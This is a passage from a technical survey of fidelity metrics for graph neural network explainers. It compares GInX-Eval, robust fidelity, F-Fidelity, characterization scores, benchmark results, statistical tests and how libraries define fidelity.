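They tested the procedure on BA-HouseGrid, a synthetic dataset in which one class has house patterns and the other has grid patterns. These patterns contain only about 6.5% of the edges, and Inverse removes all the other edges first. Without fine-tuning, the GNN's accuracy fell even as Inverse removed these uninformative edges. With fine-tuning, accuracy stayed constant for Inverse but dropped sharply for Truth. They saw a similar contrast for Inverse on MUTAG. Accuracy depends only on labels, so these experiments show that strange inputs can flip labels even when the evaluator has removed nothing relevant.

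Fine-tuning also changed how real explainers ranked. Gradient-based methods and Occlusion, which removes parts of the input to see how the output changes, had often ranked best on the original score, but they had the lowest GInX scores on every dataset except Benzene. On those same datasets, however, Random did about as well as Truth, which makes the score hard to interpret. Amara and colleagues suggest that random deletion removes a few of the important edges, which is enough to damage the pattern.

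The remedy doesn't answer the original question, because it tests a fine-tuned GNN rather than the one the explanation describes. Suppose mutagenic molecules contain both an NH<sub>2</sub> and an NO<sub>2</sub> group, and the original GNN uses only NO<sub>2</sub>. An explainer correctly identifies NO<sub>2</sub>, and the evaluator removes it everywhere. During fine-tuning, the GNN can learn to use NH<sub>2</sub> instead, so its accuracy barely changes and the correct explanation looks uninformative. GInX-Eval measures how hard it is to learn the true labels without the removed edges. It provides little evidence about which edges the original model used, and none about changes in that model's probabilities.

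*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) discusses another problem with an older procedure for image classifiers that also retrains the model on inputs altered by the explainer. The pattern of deletions can reveal the class. For example, if an explainer removes rings from toxic molecules and chains from harmless ones, a retrained model can learn to predict toxicity from which part is missing. The same objection applies to GInX-Eval, because it fine-tunes the model on inputs with each explainer's deletions.

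The procedure also takes a lot of computation, because every explainer needs a separate round of fine-tuning for each share of edges. Amara and colleagues propose it for validating other metrics and ground-truth explanations rather than for routine use.

*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) proposes a measure that is further from fidelity. Its method trains new GNNs to ignore the nodes that an explainer marks as irrelevant, then tests them on graphs that differ from the training data, such as heavier molecules. The score is the percentage improvement in performance over a GNN trained without this guidance. It tests whether the explanation identifies real causes of the true label. If the original GNN wrongly relied on a chlorine atom, an explainer that correctly marked that atom as relevant would probably get a low score.

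### Robust fidelity

Zheng and colleagues leave the GNN unchanged and make smaller alterations to the graph. To measure Fidelity+, they delete a random part of the explanation instead of all of it. To measure Fidelity−, they keep the explanation together with a random part of the rest of the graph. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, in *Extended Abstract*, a short version of the paper, write the two scores for one graph $G$ with explanation $S$ as follows, with minor changes in notation:

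$$\text{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+} = f(G)_y - \mathbb{E}\left[f\big(G - E_{\alpha_1}(S)\big)_y\right]$$

$$\text{Fid}_{\alpha_2,-} = f(G)_y - \mathbb{E}\left[f\big(S + E_{\alpha_2}(G - S)\big)_y\right]$$

Here $f(\cdot)_y$ is the GNN's probability for the graph's label $y$, and $E_\alpha$ selects each edge with probability $\alpha$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many random selections, 50 in the main experiments.

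With $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$, the robust scores equal the ordinary ones. With $\alpha_1 = 0$ and $\alpha_2 = 1$, the graph never changes, so both scores are always 0. Zheng and colleagues use $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$. If a molecule has 30 bonds and the explanation contains 10 of them, the ordinary Fidelity+ deletes all 10, while the robust version deletes one on average. The ordinary Fidelity− deletes the other 20, while the robust version deletes two on average.

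The scores were tested on explanations made by removing correct edges from the ground truth and adding wrong ones. As an explanation gets further from the ground truth, Fidelity+ should fall and Fidelity− should rise, so the ideal rank correlation between score and distance is −1 for Fidelity+ and 1 for Fidelity−. The table shows these correlations for a graph convolutional network. Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid are synthetic datasets for node classification.

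| Dataset | Fidelity+ | Robust Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Robust Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | −0.21 | 0.99 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| BA-2motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −0.28 | 1.00 |

The improvement is large on three of the four datasets. With GIN, the ordinary scores already worked well on BA-2motifs and MUTAG, but on Tree-Grid both the ordinary and the robust scores ranked the explanations in almost exactly the wrong order. Zheng and colleagues suspect that GIN generalises poorly on that task.

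These correlations measure agreement with explanations that humans specified. Zheng and colleagues assume that an accurate GNN uses the patterns in those explanations, which is reasonable for the synthetic datasets. The assumption is less certain for MUTAG, where the convolutional network labelled only 81% of the test molecules correctly.

They also compare the correct explanation of a single graph with an adversarial one, chosen to score well despite being wrong.

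| Dataset and explanation | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Robust Fidelity+ | Robust Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2motifs, correct | −0.012 | −0.036 | 0.169 | 0.002 |
| BA-2motifs, adversarial | −0.010 | −0.052 | 0.009 | 0.103 |
| MUTAG, correct | 0.619 | 0.627 | 0.092 | 0.303 |
| MUTAG, adversarial | 0.697 | −0.030 | 0.056 | 0.352 |

The adversarial explanation has the better ordinary Fidelity− on both datasets. On BA-2motifs its advantage is tiny and exists only because the measure counts the sign of the change in probability. In absolute terms, the correct explanation is closer to the original probability (0.036 away, against 0.052). The failure on MUTAG is more serious, because the correct explanation on its own lowers the probability by 0.627, while the adversarial one almost reproduces the original probability.

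Comparing labels instead of probabilities would not have helped with the MUTAG molecule. The correct explanation lowers the probability by 0.627, so the probability must have been at least 0.627 before and at most 0.373 after. With two classes, this means the label flips. The adversarial explanation slightly raises the probability, so the label stays the same. Accuracy fidelity would therefore score the correct explanation as a complete failure and the adversarial one as a complete success.

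The correct explanation gets the better robust scores in both cases, but only narrowly on MUTAG. Deleting about a tenth of the edges outside the correct explanation there still lowers the probability by 0.303. Either the GNN is fragile, or it relies on atoms outside the accepted explanation.

Sampling also improves accuracy fidelity, which uses labels. An appendix to the robust fidelity paper gives those results only as heat maps, so we can't tell how much accuracy fidelity gained compared with probability fidelity. But the results compare labels with and without sampling, so the improvement comes from the smaller alterations. This suggests that using labels doesn't solve the problem by itself.

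Small alterations make accuracy fidelity, in particular, less able to distinguish between explanations. If an explanation has only two edges and $\alpha_1$ is 0.1, then in 81% of the samples both edges remain and the GNN receives the original graph. Even when an edge is removed, a confident prediction may not flip. Many explanations could therefore tie at or near 0 on accuracy fidelity but differ on probability fidelity. Raising $\alpha_1$ gives a stronger signal but brings back the strange inputs. On Tree-Cycles, the correlation for Fidelity+ had the wrong sign once $\alpha_1$ exceeded 0.2.

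The robust scores took about 4 to 17 times as long to compute as the ordinary ones. According to the short version of the paper, the method reduces the problem of strange inputs but does not eliminate it.

### F-Fidelity

To compute F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the classifier on inputs with random parts removed, up to a fixed share $\beta$ of each input. The removed parts don't depend on any explainer, so the deletions can't reveal the class in the way described above, and the same copy can be used to evaluate every explainer. The evaluator then deletes random parts of the explanation, or of the rest of the input, but never more than the maximum share removed during fine-tuning.

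If the input has $n$ parts and the explanation has $s$, the shares to delete are

$$\alpha^+ = \min\left(\alpha^+_{\text{orig}},\; \frac{\beta n}{s}\right) \qquad \alpha^- = \min\left(\alpha^-_{\text{orig}},\; \frac{\beta n}{n-s}\right)$$

where $\alpha^+_{\text{orig}}$ and $\alpha^-_{\text{orig}}$ are the shares the evaluator first chose. (Here $\alpha^-$ is the share deleted, whereas $\alpha_2$ in robust fidelity is the share kept.) For example, suppose an input has 100 parts, the explanation has 40 and $\beta$ is 0.1. An evaluator who wanted to delete half of the explanation would remove 20 parts, but the limit is 10, so $\alpha^+$ is 0.25.

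Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to explanations from established methods. A good metric should rank the noisier explanations lower. All the scores in these experiments use labels, so they show how the ordinary, uncorrected label version performs. The main experiments covered images, time series and text, but not graphs.

For GradCAM explanations of a classifier of small photographs (CIFAR-100), the rank correlation between the noise in an explanation and its Fidelity+ score should have been −1. It was 0.81 for the ordinary label version, so noisier explanations generally looked more necessary. The older retraining procedure did even worse, at 0.99. Sampling alone reduced the correlation to 0.20, and F-Fidelity reduced it to −0.60. Fidelity− ranked the explanations perfectly with all four methods, so the distortion affected only Fidelity+.

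The ordinary label version doesn't always perform this badly. With the same explainer on another image dataset, its correlation for Fidelity+ was −0.97. It also did very well on text, where the classifiers were robust to missing words. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend first measuring the model's accuracy while deleting random parts of the input. If accuracy barely falls, ordinary fidelity is probably adequate. This check takes little compute and would be sensible for graph classifiers too, although random deletions may not resemble those an explainer makes.

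F-Fidelity still scores a fine-tuned copy instead of the original model. An evaluator can compare the two models' labels and probabilities on unaltered inputs. If they often disagree, the evaluator may learn little about the original from the score. But agreement doesn't prove that the models work the same way.

### The choice of alterations and comparison

Azzolin and colleagues separate two choices that are easy to confuse: which altered graphs the evaluator tests, and how the evaluator compares the predictions. For sufficiency, the general formula mentioned earlier is

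$$\text{Suf} = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_R}\left[d\big(f(G) \,\|\, f(G')\big)\right]$$

where $p_R$ is a probability distribution over altered graphs that still contain the explanation, and $d$ is the measure of change, which they call a divergence. Necessity uses altered graphs that keep everything outside the explanation. Existing scores for sufficiency differ on both choices.

| Score | Alteration | Comparison |
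|---|---|---|
| Unfaithfulness | Set features outside the explanation to zero | KL divergence |
| Fidelity− | Delete everything outside the explanation | One probability, or the label |
| Robust Fidelity− | Delete random edges outside the explanation | One probability, or the label |
| Probability of sufficiency | Multiply node features by importance scores | Whether the label changes |

The choice between accuracy fidelity and probability fidelity determines how predictions are compared, but not how the input is altered. In the MUTAG case above, the adversarial explanation ranked above the correct one whether probabilities or labels were compared. Changing how the input was altered reversed that ranking. One molecule can't show which choice usually matters more, but it does show that a report should state both.

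Azzolin and colleagues also show that popular metrics can be insensitive to how many irrelevant edges an explanation contains. For example, if a nitro group is enough for the prediction, adding ten irrelevant bonds to the explanation may not change the label or the probability, in which case neither version of Fidelity− penalises them.

The strictest version of sufficiency requires that no change outside the explanation affect the output. Azzolin and colleagues prove that for injective GNNs, perfectly faithful explanations are completely uninformative. Roughly, an injective network gives different outputs to different graphs, so only an explanation that includes the whole graph can meet the requirement. Comparing labels would relax this requirement, because many small changes in probability don't change the label. A small explanation could then be perfectly sufficient, but only in the sense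 that it preserves the label.

*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) shows how little that may mean. The paper considers "trivial explanations", the smallest subgraphs from which the GNN still predicts the same label. These are perfectly sufficient by accuracy fidelity when the evaluator keeps only the explanation. But the paper proves that for some tasks their overall faithfulness is zero. It defines overall faithfulness as the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, both on a scale where higher is better:

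$$\text{Faith} = \frac{2 \times \text{Suf} \times \text{Nec}}{\text{Suf} + \text{Nec}}$$

The combined score is zero if either part is zero. Suppose a GNN predicts "non-toxic" unless it finds a nitro group, and the explanation of its prediction for a harmless molecule is a single carbon atom. That atom alone still gets the label "non-toxic", so Fidelity− on labels is perfect even though the explanation is worthless. Deleting the atom from the molecule doesn't change the label, so Fidelity+ on labels is zero, which is a good reason to report it as well.

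A related failure affects self-explainable GNNs, which choose a subgraph and then classify the graph from it. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin et al., 2026) shows that such models can be as accurate as possible while producing explanations unrelated to how they infer the label. Most faithfulness metrics can fail to detect this. For example, the first part of the model could work out the class and then select a carbon atom for "toxic" or an oxygen atom for "non-toxic" to signal the class to the second part. The selected atom alone would reproduce both the label and the probability, even though it had nothing to do with toxicity.

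Azzolin et al. found that these explanations can arise naturally, and that an attacker can plant them to hide a model's use of sensitive attributes. They propose a faithfulness metric that reliably marks such explanations as unfaithful in both cases.

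## Comparing explainers of graph classifiers

A fidelity score depends on the explainer, the model, the test graphs and the size of the explanations, so a fair comparison changes only the explainer. The procedure below suits explainers that select part of each graph, but not those that describe a whole model with a set of rules.

### The model and the test graphs

The evaluator should train one GNN and use it unchanged for every explainer, because the same explainer can get very different scores on different GNNs. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, tested the explainer DeepLIFT on the MUTAG molecules. DeepLIFT got 0.30 with a GIN and 0.02 with a GCN on a score that combines Fidelity+ and Fidelity−, where higher is better.

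The test graphs should be new to both the GNN and the explainer. PGExplainer and some other explainers learn from many graphs before they explain any, so they would have an advantage on graphs they had already seen. Longa and colleagues score explanations on the GNN's own training graphs, arguing that an explanation should show what the model learned. That is reasonable for explainers that treat each graph separately.

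If one class is rare, the evaluator should oversample it. In *GraphFramEx*'s case study of eBay transactions, only about 1.5% are fraudulent, so a random sample of 100 would contain one or two frauds. The study explains only the fraudulent transactions.

Every explainer also needs a score on every graph. Longa and colleagues discard a graph for any explainer whose mask is almost flat, with less than 0.001 between its highest and lowest weights, but keep it for the other explainers. Although a flat mask is uninformative, discarding it means that an explainer that often fails is judged only on its successes. Breaking the ties at random would be fairer, because a failed explanation would then get the score of a random one.

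### Explanations of equal size

Most explainers return soft masks, which the evaluator has to convert into hard ones. An early version of *GraphFramEx* compares three ways to do this.

| Rule | What it keeps | What determines the size |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Every edge with a weight above, say, 0.5 | The explainer |
| Sparsity | The same share of every graph | The graph |
| Top-k | The same number of edges in every graph | The evaluator |

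A weight threshold is unfair because explainers use different scales. Some give even their most important edges a weight below 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 would remove every edge. Sparsity and top-k both avoid this problem, but they differ in how many edges they keep from large and small graphs. A sparsity of 0.7 keeps 6 bonds of a 20-bond molecule and 60 of a 200-bond one, whereas a top-10 rule keeps 10 of each. *GraphFramEx* uses top-k because people can only make sense of a limited number of edges. Yuan and colleagues recommend comparing explainers at equal sparsity, which is the better choice if some graphs are so small that 10 edges are most of the graph.

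Two details can prevent explanations from matching in size. Software often stores a chemical bond as two directed edges, so the top 10 edges may be only five bonds. Also, some explainers score nodes while others score edges, so the evaluator has to convert one type of mask to the other. Longa and colleagues give each node the average weight of its edges. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* instead counts a node as important if it touches at least one important edge. A node with one edge of weight 0.9 and three of weight 0.1 gets 0.3 under the averaging rule, but it is important under the second rule.

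The size of an explanation can easily affect its fidelity more than the choice of explainer does. *PAGE* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often a GNN gave an explanation the same label as the whole molecule. These are some of its results on Mutagenicity, a set of about 4,300 molecules.

| Explainer | 50% of edges kept | 70% kept | 90% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 65.0% | 66.4% | 78.3% |
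| Gem | 66.4% | 71.4% | 81.8% |
| OrphicX | 61.9% | 72.8% | 80.1% |
| PAGE | 63.5% | 72.3% | 83.4% |

At each size, the best and worst of these explainers are less than 7 percentage points apart, while keeping 90% of the edges instead of 50% raises scores by 13 to 20 points. The leader also changes, from Gem at 50% to OrphicX at 70% and PAGE at 90%, so a comparison at a single size can be misleading. Plotting the scores over a range of sizes is better, with most weight given to sizes that people could use, because an explanation that contains 90% of a molecule doesn't explain much.

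If the explanation is the whole graph, the GNN receives its original input, so Fidelity− is exactly 0 on both labels and probabilities. Fidelity+ may also be high, because deleting the explanation leaves an empty graph, and if the GNN predicts "non-toxic" for an empty graph, every "toxic" label flips. Computing both scores therefore doesn't protect against explanations that include too much of the graph.

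An explanation can include the whole graph by accident. *Quantifying Explanation Quality* describes a procedure that finds the pattern each explainer selects most often, then marks every occurrence of that pattern as important. On synthetic graphs, the pattern often shrank to a path of three nodes. Such paths occur almost everywhere, so the procedure marked every node as important.

When an explainer determines the size of its own explanations, the evaluator can cut the other explainers' masks to the same number of edges for each graph. Chen and colleagues seem not to have done this for their own explainer, SeeExplainer. They averaged each explainer's score over sparsity levels from 0.5 to 0.9. SeeExplainer's score differed by less than a millionth between levels, while the other explainers' scores typically differed by several hundredths. SeeExplainer evidently returned the same explanation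 at every level, while the other explainers' explanations shrank from half of the graph to a tenth. SeeExplainer's lead is large (0.88 against 0.58 for the next best on Mutagenicity with a GCN), but part of it may come from this difference in explanation size.

### A random baseline

A random explainer gives every edge a random weight, and the evaluator cuts its masks in the same way as the other explainers' masks. The random explainer's score shows how much fidelity an explanation of that size has by chance.

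It is hard to tell whether a fidelity score is good without knowing how random explanations score on the same dataset. In the benchmark by Yuan and colleagues, Grad-CAM had a Fidelity+ of 0.20 on the molecule dataset BBBP, which was better than the 0.12 for random explanations. DeepLIFT had almost the same score, 0.22, on the synthetic dataset BA-2Motifs, but this was much worse than the 0.49 for random explanations there.

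Scores for random masks vary, so it is best to average several masks for each graph. Random edges also tend to be scattered, which makes the input unusual. An explainer could therefore beat this baseline partly because it returns connected pieces, even if they are the wrong ones. A second baseline that picks a random connected subgraph of the same size would show how much of the advantage comes from being connected.

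*GraphFramEx* includes baselines that use the graph's structure but ignore the GNN. One is personalized PageRank, which ranks edges by how easily a random walk reaches them from the node whose label needs explaining. It did better than all the real explainers on the synthetic datasets. Since PageRank doesn't use the model, it can't be describing how the model works, which suggests that those datasets are too easy. The correct explanation is always a pattern surrounding the node, so any method that favours nearby edges will find most of it. *GraphFramEx* only tests node classification, but a similar check makes sense for graph classifiers.

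### Scoring and testing the difference

The evaluator runs the GNN once on each whole graph, then twice for each explainer, once on the explanation alone and once on the graph with the explanation deleted. Comparing seven explainers therefore takes 15 runs per graph. If the evaluator saves all the class probabilities, it can compute both the label and probability versions of Fidelity+ and Fidelity− without further runs.

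The explainers are all scored on the same graphs, so a statistical test should compare them graph by graph. McNemar's test is the standard choice for labels. Suppose two explainers have the following results when the evaluator keeps only the explanation from each of 200 molecules.

| | B preserves the label | B flips the label |
|---|---|---|
| **A preserves the label** | 148 | 22 |
| **A flips the label** | 8 | 22 |

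A flips 30 labels and B flips 44, so Fidelity− is 0.15 for A and 0.22 for B. Like the earlier comparison of label flips, McNemar's test uses only the molecules on which the explainers differ. These 30 split 22 to 8 in A's favour. If each were equally likely to favour either explainer, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be

$$p = 2\sum_{k=22}^{30}\binom{30}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{30} \approx 0.016$$

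An unpaired test, which treats the two flip rates as coming from separate sets of molecules, would give a p-value of about 0.07.

For probabilities, a paired bootstrap does the same job:

1. For each graph, subtract B's change in probability from A's.
2. Draw as many graphs as there are in the test set, at random and with replacement, and average their differences.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

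If the range excludes 0, the difference is unlikely to be due to which graphs happen to be in the test set. The bootstrap doesn't assume that the differences are normally distributed, which is useful with a confident GNN because most changes are close to 0 and a few are close to 1.

Seven explainers make 21 pairs, so at the 5% level we would expect about one false positive even if all seven were equally good. Holm's method corrects for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. If the p-value of 0.016 above were the smallest of 21, it would become 0.34, well above the 5% threshold. An evaluator who only wants to know whether one new explainer beats the best existing one can avoid most of this correction by choosing that comparison in advance.

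Readers can't run these tests on published averages, because the tests require the results for each graph. Publishing the saved probabilities would let anyone compute either version of fidelity and test the differences.

### An early benchmark

Yuan and colleagues compared seven explainers with a random baseline on six datasets, using the probability version of both scores. The table shows their results for two datasets at a sparsity of 0.7, meaning that each explanation keeps 30% of the graph. BBBP contains molecules labelled by whether they cross the blood–brain barrier. Graph-Twitter contains tweets represented as graphs, with words as nodes, and labelled with one of three sentiments.

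| Explainer | BBBP, Fidelity+ | BBBP, Fidelity− | Graph-Twitter, Fidelity+ | Graph-Twitter, Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | 0.4521 | −0.0169 | 0.2836 | −0.1085 |
| GNN-GI | 0.3051 | 0.0039 | 0.2593 | −0.0715 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.3039 | −0.0002 | 0.2336 | −0.0382 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.2036 | 0.0456 | 0.2418 | −0.0245 |
| PGExplainer | 0.1464 | 0.1183 | 0.1704 | 0.0887 |
| Random | 0.1212 | 0.2168 | 0.1342 | 0.2825 |
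| GNNExplainer | 0.1057 | 0.1647 | 0.1452 | 0.1848 |
| GNN-LRP | 0.0860 | 0.1746 | 0.1931 | 0.2060 |

SubgraphX has the best scores in all four columns. On BBBP, deleting the parts that GNNExplainer selected lowered the probability less than deleting random parts, although keeping only the selected parts preserved the probability better than keeping only random ones. Yuan and colleagues recommended SubgraphX as a baseline for all future studies, but GNNExplainer and PGExplainer only for node classification.

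SubgraphX's lead warrants caution. It searches for connected subgraphs and rates each candidate by how much it contributes to the GNN's output, which is close to what Fidelity+ measures. Three of the benchmark's four authors also helped develop SubgraphX. SubgraphX's Fidelity− of −0.1085 on Graph-Twitter leads the column only because lower values count as better, and Grad-CAM's average of −0.0245 is closer to 0.

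Yuan and colleagues also took the results as evidence that the metrics work, since most explainers beat the random baseline. But the same comparison can't test both the explainers and the metrics, because when GNNExplainer does no better than random, the cause could be either GNNExplainer or Fidelity+.

Later work gives reasons to doubt the metric. When Zheng and colleagues gradually removed edges from the correct explanations in BA-2motifs, Fidelity+ rose at first and peaked after they had removed half of the correct edges. Amara and colleagues found that random explanations could score better than correct ones. Both results suggest that the benchmark partly measured the GNN's reaction to strange inputs.

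Later results also cast doubt on the recommendations for node classification. On ten real datasets, *GraphFramEx* ranks Saliency, a simple gradient method, above GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX. That ranking uses labels and explanations of 10 edges, so it doesn't directly test the earlier ranking, but it shows how much the order depends on the set-up. Longa and colleagues add that the benchmark covered only a simple GCN, so it can't show how other types of GNN would affect the explanations.

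The benchmark's ranking is therefore mainly of historical interest. SubgraphX still scored 0.45 on Fidelity+, compared with 0.12 for the random baseline, which is good evidence that deleting its subgraphs disrupts that GNN more than deleting scattered edges does.

### The characterization score

It is often convenient to have one number for both sufficiency and necessity. *GraphFramEx* proposes the characterization score, which is the weighted harmonic mean of Fidelity+ and 1 − Fidelity−:

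$$\text{charact} = \frac{w_+ + w_-}{\dfrac{w_+}{\text{Fidelity+}} + \dfrac{w_-}{1 - \text{Fidelity−}}}$$

The weights $w_+$ and $w_-$ add up to 1, and are usually 0.5 each. For a Fidelity+ of 0.6 and a Fidelity− of 0.2,

$$\text{charact} = \frac{2 \times 0.6 \times 0.8}{0.6 + 0.8} \approx 0.69$$

The harmonic mean of 0.6 and 0.8 is 0.69, close to their ordinary average of 0.70. It falls well below the ordinary average when only one of the values is low. If Fidelity+ and Fidelity− are both 0.95, deleting the explanation nearly always flips the label, but so does keeping only the explanation. The ordinary average of Fidelity+ (0.95) and 1 − Fidelity− (0.05) is 0.50, while the characterization score, which is their harmonic mean, is only 0.095.

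*GraphFramEx* computes the score from labels. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives the same formula but defines fidelity with probabilities. The two definitions can lead to opposite conclusions. For the four molecules in the section on rankings, A's explanations preserved every label and B's stayed closer to the original probabilities. Suppose the evaluator also deletes the explanations from the molecules and gets these results.

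| Molecule | Whole molecule | Without A's explanation | Without B's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Combining these with the earlier results for Fidelity− gives two characterization scores for each explainer.

| Explainer | Version | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Characterization score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
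| A | Labels | 0.50 | 0 | 0.67 |
| B | Labels | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A | Probabilities | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| B | Probabilities | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.49 |

Explainer A does better on accuracy fidelity, while explainer B does better on probability fidelity. A's characterization score falls from 0.67 to 0.38 when probability fidelity replaces accuracy fidelity, even though its explanations are the same, so a characterization score means little unless the paper specifies which fidelity was used.

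Using signed changes in probability causes a further problem, because a negative Fidelity− makes 1 − Fidelity− greater than 1, which raises the characterization score. SubgraphX's results on Graph-Twitter give a score of 0.452. If its explanations had reproduced every probability exactly, Fidelity− would be 0 and the score would be 0.442. Using absolute changes avoids this problem.

Longa and colleagues use the same formula with equal weights and call it "f1-fidelity", after the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The inputs to the formula are signed changes in probability, averaged over many thresholds for each mask. Averaging avoids an arbitrary choice of threshold, but it doesn't ensure that the explanations being compared are the same size. If one explainer gives most nodes a weight near 0.9 and another gives most nodes a weight near 0.1, the first keeps most of the graph at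 nearly every threshold and the second keeps very little.

They also combine the two parts for each graph and then average over the graphs, whereas *GraphFramEx* averages first and then combines. Suppose one explanation is perfectly necessary but not at all sufficient, and another is the reverse. Combining first gives 0 for both, so the average is 0. Averaging first gives 0.5 for each part and a combined score of 0.5, even though each explanation fails completely on one part.

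With labels, combining the parts for each graph gives the share of graphs for which keeping the explanation preserves the label and deleting it flips the label. This share is easier to interpret than a harmonic mean, and an evaluator can compute it from the same saved predictions. For both A and B, it is two molecules out of four. A leads in the label version of the characterization score only because of molecules 1 and 2, where its explanations are sufficient but not necessary.

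### What "fidelity" means in libraries and papers

DIG (Dive into Graphs), the library that Yuan and colleagues developed, computes fidelity from probabilities, whereas the `fidelity` function in PyTorch Geometric compares labels. For the molecule in the first section, the probabilities are 0.90 for the whole molecule, 0.62 for the explanation alone and 0.55 without the explanation. The two libraries give these results.

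| | DIG | PyTorch Geometric |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity+ | 0.35 | 0 |
| Fidelity− | 0.28 | 0 |
| Name in the code | `fidelity` and `fidelity_inv` | `fidelity`, which returns both |
| Soft masks | Cuts them to a chosen sparsity | Uses them as they are |

In DIG, "fidelity" on its own therefore means Fidelity+. The documentation describes the `label` setting as the true label, with a default of 0. Anyone who wants to explain the GNN's own predictions should set `label` to the predicted class.

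PyTorch Geometric's `characterization_score` function accepts any two numbers and has no way to check whether they come from labels or probabilities. It also stops with a division-by-zero error if Fidelity+ is 0 and the input is an ordinary Python number, which is what the library's `fidelity` function returns. This will happen often with single graphs, because their label-based scores can only be 0 or 1.

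The other function, `fidelity_curve_auc`, computes the area under a curve of Fidelity+ divided by 1 − Fidelity−. This ratio goes up when an explanation becomes less sufficient, so a larger area doesn't necessarily mean better explanations. With a Fidelity+ of 0.6, for example, the ratio is 0.75 if Fidelity− is 0.2 and 1.2 if Fidelity− is 0.5. The function cites *GraphFramEx*, where the curve was probably meant to be a plot of Fidelity+ and 1 − Fidelity− against each other.

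Qiu and colleagues report both versions of fidelity under other names. Their "accuracy" on real molecules is label agreement between the explanation and the whole graph, their "fidelity" is the probability version of Fidelity+, and their "infidelity" is the probability version of Fidelity−. They describe sparsity as the size of the explanation relative to the graph, but agreement in their results rises with "1 − sparsity", which only makes sense if sparsity is the share of the graph left out. The confusion may go back to Yuan and colleagues, who describe sparsity as the fraction of features selected but give a formula for the fraction left out.

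*Quantifying Explanation Quality* swaps the plus and minus signs. Its introductory sentence gives the usual meaning of Fidelity+, as the change when the important parts are missing. But the formulas that follow define Fidelity+ as the share of labels that flip when only the important parts remain, and Fidelity− as the share that flip without them. The paper then puts these into the standard characterization formula, which turns the score upside down. If keeping the explanation flips 20% of the labels and deleting it flips 60%, the score should be 0.69, but these definitions give

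$$\frac{2 \times 0.2 \times 0.4}{0.2 + 0.4} \approx 0.27$$

A perfect explanation would score 0 and a useless one could score 1. The swap doesn't affect the paper's main results, which use a different metric, but anyone who copied the definitions would rank explainers in the wrong order.

Chen and colleagues use "fidelity" for Fidelity+ minus Fidelity−. If $\phi$ is the model's output for the true class, $G$ the graph and $S$ the explanation, this is

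$$\big(\phi(G) - \phi(G \setminus S)\big) - \big(\phi(G) - \phi(S)\big) = \phi(S) - \phi(G \setminus S)$$

The output for the whole graph cancels out of the score, so the score doesn't measure how well the explanation reproduces the original prediction. Suppose the GNN gives "toxic" a probability of 0.60 for a whole molecule and 0.20 once the explanation is removed. An explanation that reproduces the 0.60 exactly scores 0.40, and one that raises it to 0.95 scores 0.75. The score is still a reasonable measure of how well an explainer separates the evidence for a class from everything else. It also matters that the score tracks the true class. On ENZYMES, for example, the paper's GNNs were right only 34% to 40% of the time, so most of the scores are for a class that the GNN didn't predict.

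### Which version recent papers report

Recent papers on explaining graph models use both versions.

| Paper | Year | What it compares | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* | 2025 | Probabilities | Absolute changes |
| *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* | 2026 | Probabilities | Predicted class |
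| Chen and colleagues | 2026 | Model outputs | True class, Fidelity+ minus Fidelity− |
| *Routing-Aware Explanations for Mixture of Experts Graph Models in Malware Detection* | 2026 | Labels | Whether the label stays the same |
| *Counterfactual Explanations for Hypergraph Neural Networks* | 2026 | Labels | Agreement, so higher is better |
| *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* | 2026 | Labels | Plus and minus swapped |

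Six papers are too few to tell which version is more common, but neither is standard, since no two of the papers define fidelity in quite the same way. Slightly older papers also differ. *The GECo algorithm for Graph Neural Networks Explanation* (2024) defines Fidelity+ and Fidelity− with predicted labels and combines them in the characterization score, while Qiu and colleagues, in the same year, used probabilities for the scores they called fidelity and infidelity.

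Fidelity scores from two papers are comparable only if both papers use the same formula, GNN, test graphs and sparsity. They rarely do, so comparing two explainers usually requires running both again on one model.

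## Comparing surrogate models and rule-based explanations

A surrogate makes its own predictions, so an evaluator can measure its fidelity without cutting up the input. The GNN and the surrogate both receive the whole molecule, which avoids the strange inputs that distort Fidelity+ and Fidelity−. But the evaluator still has to choose between labels and probabilities, and some explanations only produce labels. (Researchers also use open language models to stand in for closed ones, which the next section covers.)

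### From label agreement to squared error

In 1995, Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published a method for extracting decision trees from trained neural networks. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, credit that paper with the definition of fidelity that they use:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(b_i, e_i)$$

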